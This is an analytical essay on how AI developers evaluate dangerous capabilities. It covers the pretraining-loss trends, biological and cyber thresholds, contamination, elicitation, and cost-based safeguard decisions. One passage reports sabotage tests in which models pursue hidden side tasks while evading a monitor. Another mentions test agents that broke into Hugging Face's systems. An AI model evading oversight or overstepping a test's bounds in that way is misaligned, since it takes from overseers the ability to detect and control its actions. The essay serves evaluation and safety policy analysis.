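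In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI reported how well its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and calculated that loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. Under these laws, steady growth in computing power removes a constant share of the remaining avoidable loss each year. If the avoidable loss starts at 0.50 and shrinks by a fifth each year, the yearly improvements are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.064.

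Theory predicts a slowdown, so a sevenfold acceleration is strong evidence that OpenAI changed how it trains its models. Practice at answering benchmark questions after pretraining can't explain the acceleration, because the measurement uses base models. A developer also can't improve its score by teaching a model to pick between four options.

Loss can still reflect task-specific training. If a company adds more code to its pretraining data, especially code in its own style, the model's loss on the company's code will fall without a matching improvement elsewhere. The test text also needs to stay the same across comparisons, because code written by one model may be easier for other models to predict. Measuring loss on several kinds of private text would help separate general improvement from a better fit to one codebase.

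The gauge also leaves out everything that models learn in post-training, including most of what makes them useful as agents. And it can't show why progress sped up. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but the acceleration in 2026 could have come from people's ideas, more computing power, help from AI, or all three. Anthropic's policy would count that acceleration only if automation plausibly explained much of the doubling. OpenAI's figures can't show whether Anthropic's models have reached the threshold, but they make it harder to assume that the whole industry is still on its old trend.

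### Low risk because of limited capability

Capability measurements support a second safety argument, about misaligned models that might sabotage a company's work. Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

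If a model is thought safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, underestimating them is more harmful than overestimating them. A company that misses a real advance will not know that its main reason for thinking the model safe no longer holds.

A general index may be a poor guide to the abilities that matter for sabotage. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without a monitoring system detecting it. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15% of attempts, but Anthropic had since strengthened its monitoring. Against the newer monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 13.9% of attempts with its written reasoning turned on and 22% with it off. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at its release.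 That conclusion depends on monitors improving about as fast as models.

Much of the evidence about automated research is still private, including most of Anthropic's internal indicators of acceleration, and the company acknowledges that these indicators lag. METR has proposed working with developers to produce and publish evidence of how much faster capabilities are growing inside their companies because of automation.

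## Biological and cyber thresholds, where a trained-in skill can be the danger

If a model does well on a test of AI research because it has practised similar tasks, a company has reason to doubt that it could do research in general. With biological weapons and cyberattacks, learning that a model has practised similar tasks can be a reason for more concern. If a developer trains a model on thousands of exercises in breaking into computers, and it becomes able to break into real ones, it is dangerous even if the training didn't improve its chemistry or legal reasoning.

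Some capability thresholds concern one harmful task, such as helping a person with little training to make a known weapon. A model trained to do that task can cross the threshold even if its skill doesn't transfer to other tasks. Other thresholds concern replacing scarce experts. People need experts mainly for problems that nobody has solved before, so a model that replaces one must have skills that carry over to new problems. For these thresholds, there is good reason to discount a high score if evidence shows that it came from practice on similar tasks.

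Skill at a test's format isn't enough to meet either kind of threshold, since a model that answers multiple-choice virology questions correctly may be little help in a laboratory. Evaluators therefore must ask how closely the test resembles the harmful task and, if the threshold concerns replacing experts, how far the skill extends.

### Thresholds for novices, specialists and automated attacks

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. It crosses CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The company has in mind a team with millions of dollars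 and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each type of risk. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, and a "Critical" one creates an unprecedented danger. The table paraphrases both companies' thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Is a narrow skill enough? |
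|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Help people with basic training to make known weapons | Yes, if it covers the steps they can't manage |
| OpenAI, High, biology | Help a novice to create a known threat | Yes, on the same condition |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team | No |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology | Enable an expert to develop a new threat, or complete the whole process without people | Possibly for the expert's helper, but not for the whole process |
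| OpenAI, High, cyber | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Yes, if it works on many systems |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's stricter biological thresholds look similar but differ in who supplies the judgement. OpenAI's wording allows that the user may be an expert, so the model only has to provide what that expert lacks, whereas Anthropic's requires the model to provide what an expert would have brought. A model with great technical skill and poor judgement could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

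### Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It said no one can be fully confident about CB-1, but it had already treated weaker models as having crossed that threshold. A commentary, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, also assumes that Mythos 5.1 is at least as dangerous as Mythos 5, although some of the biologists who tested the newer model disagreed.

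Three automated tests were relevant to CB-1. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 mark Anthropic considers notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.22. The last test concerned evading the safety checks at companies that make DNA. The model met every criterion for only one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that the scores predict whether the designs would work.

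Small differences on these tests mean little. When Anthropic recently updated the Virology Capabilities Test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 switched rank, although neither had been retrained. Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version and trailed by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one.

For CB-2, Anthropic used two tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In one, a model receives measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicts the measurements for others, and designs new sequences that should score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of these people at design and above the 90th at prediction. In the other test, the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus, of a kind used to carry gene therapies,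 will assemble properly. Using only its own knowledge, Mythos 5.1 did better than a standard program built for proteins.

Dyno has not published the sequences, so memorised answers can't explain these results. Practice on similar modelling tasks could explain them, and that would matter a good deal for CB-2. Anthropic calls both tests necessary but insufficient, because a model able to design new weapons would probably pass them, but a model that can't might pass too.

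Experts who tried to use the model for harmful projects found it less impressive. The biologists gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it matches a world-leading expert. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. Two chemists considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

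Anthropic concluded from this work that the model's weaknesses meant it could not replace a top specialist. It rarely proposed anything that reviewers considered new, and it tended to settle on the same design however they prompted it. It accepted the user's framing of a problem and made optimistic plans that it revised only when challenged. Some of its figures were guesses, and it sometimes misreported published findings. Users who knew the field caught these mistakes, but others left them in their work, so the model's output still needed an expert to check it.

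An invented calculation shows how weak judgement can outweigh a high test score. Suppose a project succeeds only if someone chooses a good idea, carries out the technical design correctly and catches the serious mistakes:

chance of success = good idea × sound design × mistakes caught

With a top specialist, a team's chances of choosing a good idea, designing it well and catching mistakes might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which multiply to 24%. With a model that is better at design but poor at the other two, they might be 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, which multiply to 2.7%, even though a test of design alone would rank the model above the specialist. But if the team's own scientists could choose ideas and catch mistakes as well as the specialist, adding the model would give 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36%. Whether the model would help more than the specialist therefore depends on which skills a realistic team lacks.

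One of Anthropic's exercises suggests that such teams may lack less than the company's conclusion implies. Five biologists with PhDs, two of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. This is weak evidence of how much the model contributed, because there were only five teams and all of them used it. The specialists also weren't world-leading, so matching them was easier than replacing the experts in the definition of CB-2 would be. Still, the results suggest that the model can make up for some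 missing expertise.

The experts also mostly used an earlier version of the model, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects this version had worse judgement than the released one. It found similar weaknesses in the released model, but says the difference between the versions modestly lowers its confidence. It had already called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company gave both models wider biological safeguards than it gave weaker ones such as Opus 5, so it acted partly as if they might have crossed the threshold.

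### Mythos Preview and real software

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, but cyber skills were the main reason it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations for defensive work, and noted that its safety policy had not required the restriction.

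Cybench, the standard set of security challenges, had become too easy to show what the model could do, so the evaluators tested it on real software. One test used the Firefox browser. The evaluators repeated it without the two easiest flaws to check whether the model's success depended on them.

Suppose two models each succeed in 80% of their attempts on a test with 50 flaws. One nearly always uses the two easiest flaws, and the other can use any of twenty. If the test were repeated without those two flaws, the first model's score would fall almost to zero, while the second might still succeed more than half the time. The repeated test therefore measures how broad the skill is. The original test is more relevant to a threshold that concerns harm to real systems, because an attacker is free to choose the easiest flaw. A model that can exploit only two flaws in a popular browser could still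 do great damage until someone fixes them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview on longer attacks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. One has 32 steps. A model that succeeded at each step 95% of the time, and couldn't retry, would complete all 32 only 19% of the time. Finishing such an attack is therefore better evidence of reliable skill than exploiting one flaw, although practice on similar simulations could also explain the result.

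Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Training concentrated on exploitation might produce this uneven result, but so might a broader improvement that helped more with exploiting flaws than with finding them. The weaker evidence about finding flaws matters for OpenAI's High threshold, which counts a model that automates both tasks. It is less reassuring to a defender who hasn't yet repaired a publicly known flaw, since an attacker doesn't need to find that one.

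### A perfect score that might have been contaminated

OpenAI faced a more direct conflict between contamination and danger with GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. Without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold, it immediately imposed stricter security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

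By 1 September the company had decided that it had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen solutions during training because the flaws were public, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it found new flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks.

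The new test addresses memorised solutions but not practice on similar exercises. That practice hardly matters for this threshold, because a model that can attack well-defended software is dangerous however it learned to do so.

Breadth does matter for one part of the definition, which requires success against *many* critical systems. All 20 flaws came from the same browser component, and the expert work that OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. These results are strong evidence that the model has the skill, but weaker evidence that the skill extends to many systems. It was still reasonable for OpenAI to act on incomplete evidence, because testing a model against every important system would take far longer than an attacker needs to find one the model can break.

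### Elicitation, early warnings and validity

A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators drew out the model's full capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies address this process, called elicitation. OpenAI tries to match what an attacker could achieve by using the highest settings, the best available software around the model, and a version that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the weights, its tests should include fine-tuning. It treats any single test result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since people keep finding better ways to use a model.

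Fine-tuning can expose skills that ordinary testing misses. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of harmful tasks as released and 70% after a day of training on similar ones. If anyone can download the weights, 70% is the relevant figure. If the company controls access and doesn't allow such training, the relevant figure may be 20%, unless someone steals the weights. For this reason, Anthropic recommends that developers consider theft and modification of models. Giving models equal practice before a test makes comparisons between them fairer. Here a similar procedure estimates how much capability an attacker could add, so the 70% can't be dismissed just because it came from training.

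Further training probably makes less difference to whether a model can replace an expert. An attacker can train a model on tasks that a program can grade, but good judgement about new research is hard to grade, and the attacker may lack the expertise to recognise it. So a CB-2 assessment should pay more attention to whether skilled people can get better ideas from the model. Anthropic found that better prompts and surrounding software reduced some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, but that gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained.

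The amount of computing power evaluators allow also affects the result. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, allowing roughly ten to a thousand times as many tokens as usual. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including the cyber ones, and newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore increasingly understate what new models can do. They note that results at high budgets show what a well-resourced attacker could achieve, while results at low budgets show what is accessible to others. Evaluators should therefore use a large budget when testing for CB-2, which concerns a well-funded team, and test smaller budgets as well for a threshold about novices.

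Before running automated tests, OpenAI sets scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. If a model exceeds them, OpenAI may study it further, such as through tests by experts or laboratory trials. An internal safety group then weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, and company leaders make the final decision.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without stronger protections. Google DeepMind (2025) says it uses early-warning tests and applies protections before a model reaches such a level. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some fields and raised the security standard for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the tracked levels trigger an assessment and proportionate protections when a risk becomes significant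 but isn't yet critical. An earlier, lighter response makes it easier to act on an uncertain score, because a mistake has smaller consequences.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to define measurable "risk tiers" in terms of capabilities. Their evaluations must match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage, and must be valid both in the test setting and as a guide to behaviour elsewhere. Format skill undermines the second kind of validity, known as external validity. But the code lets companies decide where a tier begins, so it can't settle whether a narrow skill is enough to reach one. OpenAI (2026) has published an account of how its practices fit the code and a Californian law, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes tiers for cyber offence and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

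### How evidence of training should change a decision

When a company adds safeguards to a model that didn't need them, the false alarm uses up time and computing power. OpenAI's recent measures give an idea of how much. The company paused some training for two weeks after the first evidence about Astra and after agents running a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would also prevent some legitimate work on repairing flaws. A false alarm in cybersecurity can therefore weaken defenders, though failing to notice that a model has crossed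 a threshold could lead to a catastrophe.

Suppose a false alarm costs 3 units and a missed crossing costs 7, each measured against what the right decision would have cost. Adding safeguards is then the better choice if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above:

3 / (3 + 7) = 30%

Before testing, the company puts that chance at 20%. A model that has crossed the threshold passes the test 90% of the time, and one that hasn't passes 30% of the time. The model passes, and the chance that it has crossed rises to:

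(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

The company then discovers that it had trained the model heavily on tasks like those in the test. If the threshold concerns expert replacement, such training makes it easier for a model to pass the test without having crossed the threshold. If 80% of models that haven't crossed it would actually pass, the chance that this model has crossed it falls to about 22%.

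Now suppose the threshold concerns one harmful task and the test closely resembles it. The training makes it more likely that the model can do the task, so the company should raise its starting estimate, say from 20% to 50%. If the model then passes the test, the estimate rises to 75%.

| Situation after a pass | Chance that the model has crossed | Expected cost without extra safeguards | Expected cost with them |
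|---|---|---|---|
| Either threshold, training unknown | 43% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Expert replacement, training known | 22% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| One harmful task, training known | 75% | 5.3 | 0.8 |

The same fact about training is therefore a reason to drop the safeguards under one threshold and keep them under the other. But if the practice had only taught the model to handle an exam's format, the company should discount the score under both.

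These costs are too close together for a catastrophic risk. If a missed crossing cost 57 units instead of 7, the cut-off would fall to 3 / 60, or 5%. The company should then keep the safeguards for expert replacement even at 22%, because the expected cost would be 12.5 units without them and 2.3 with them. It should already have added them before the test, when its estimate was 20%. It could justify leaving them off only if the model failed the test, which would lower the chance to about 3%, and only if the company had elicited the model's abilities well. When a missed crossing is that costly, evidence of task-specific training will rarely change the decision, though it can still change what the company should publicly say about the model.

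That fits how both companies acted. OpenAI tightened security when it could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed, and Anthropic widened its biological safeguards even though it judged that CB-2 had not been crossed.

### "It was only trained to do that"

A company that wants to release a model has a motive to explain away a worrying score. Task-specific training is a convenient excuse, because developers train leading models on so many kinds of task that some will resemble almost any test. In the example, a company could lower its own estimate from 43% to 22%, below its 30% cut-off, just by asserting that the model had been trained on similar tasks, and outsiders couldn't check that claim.

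Anthropic's biological assessment is open to this suspicion. Mythos 5.1 passed the main marks on the Dyno tests, yet the company based its decision on experts' impressions of the model's weaknesses. It had a good reason, since the tests measure only part of what a specialist does. But if passing can never show that a model has crossed CB-2, the automated tests can only delay concern, and outsiders need to know what result would settle whether it has. Anthropic could state in advance, for example, how many independent experts would have to rate a model as world-leading, or how well non-specialists using the model would have to perform compared with top specialists.

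Refusing to discount any score would also be a mistake. Companies would then treat every model that had mastered a familiar test as a potential weapons expert, block useful research, and teach their staff to ignore alarms. A company that wants to discount a score because the model practiced for the test should have to show that the model does markedly worse on new tasks that require the same ability, and an outside evaluator should choose those tasks. OpenAI set a useful precedent with ExploitBench when it responded to possible contamination by running a new test instead of dropping the result. The discount should also apply only where transfer matters. If a threshold concerns one harmful task, a company that says it trained the model to do that task has confirmed the danger.
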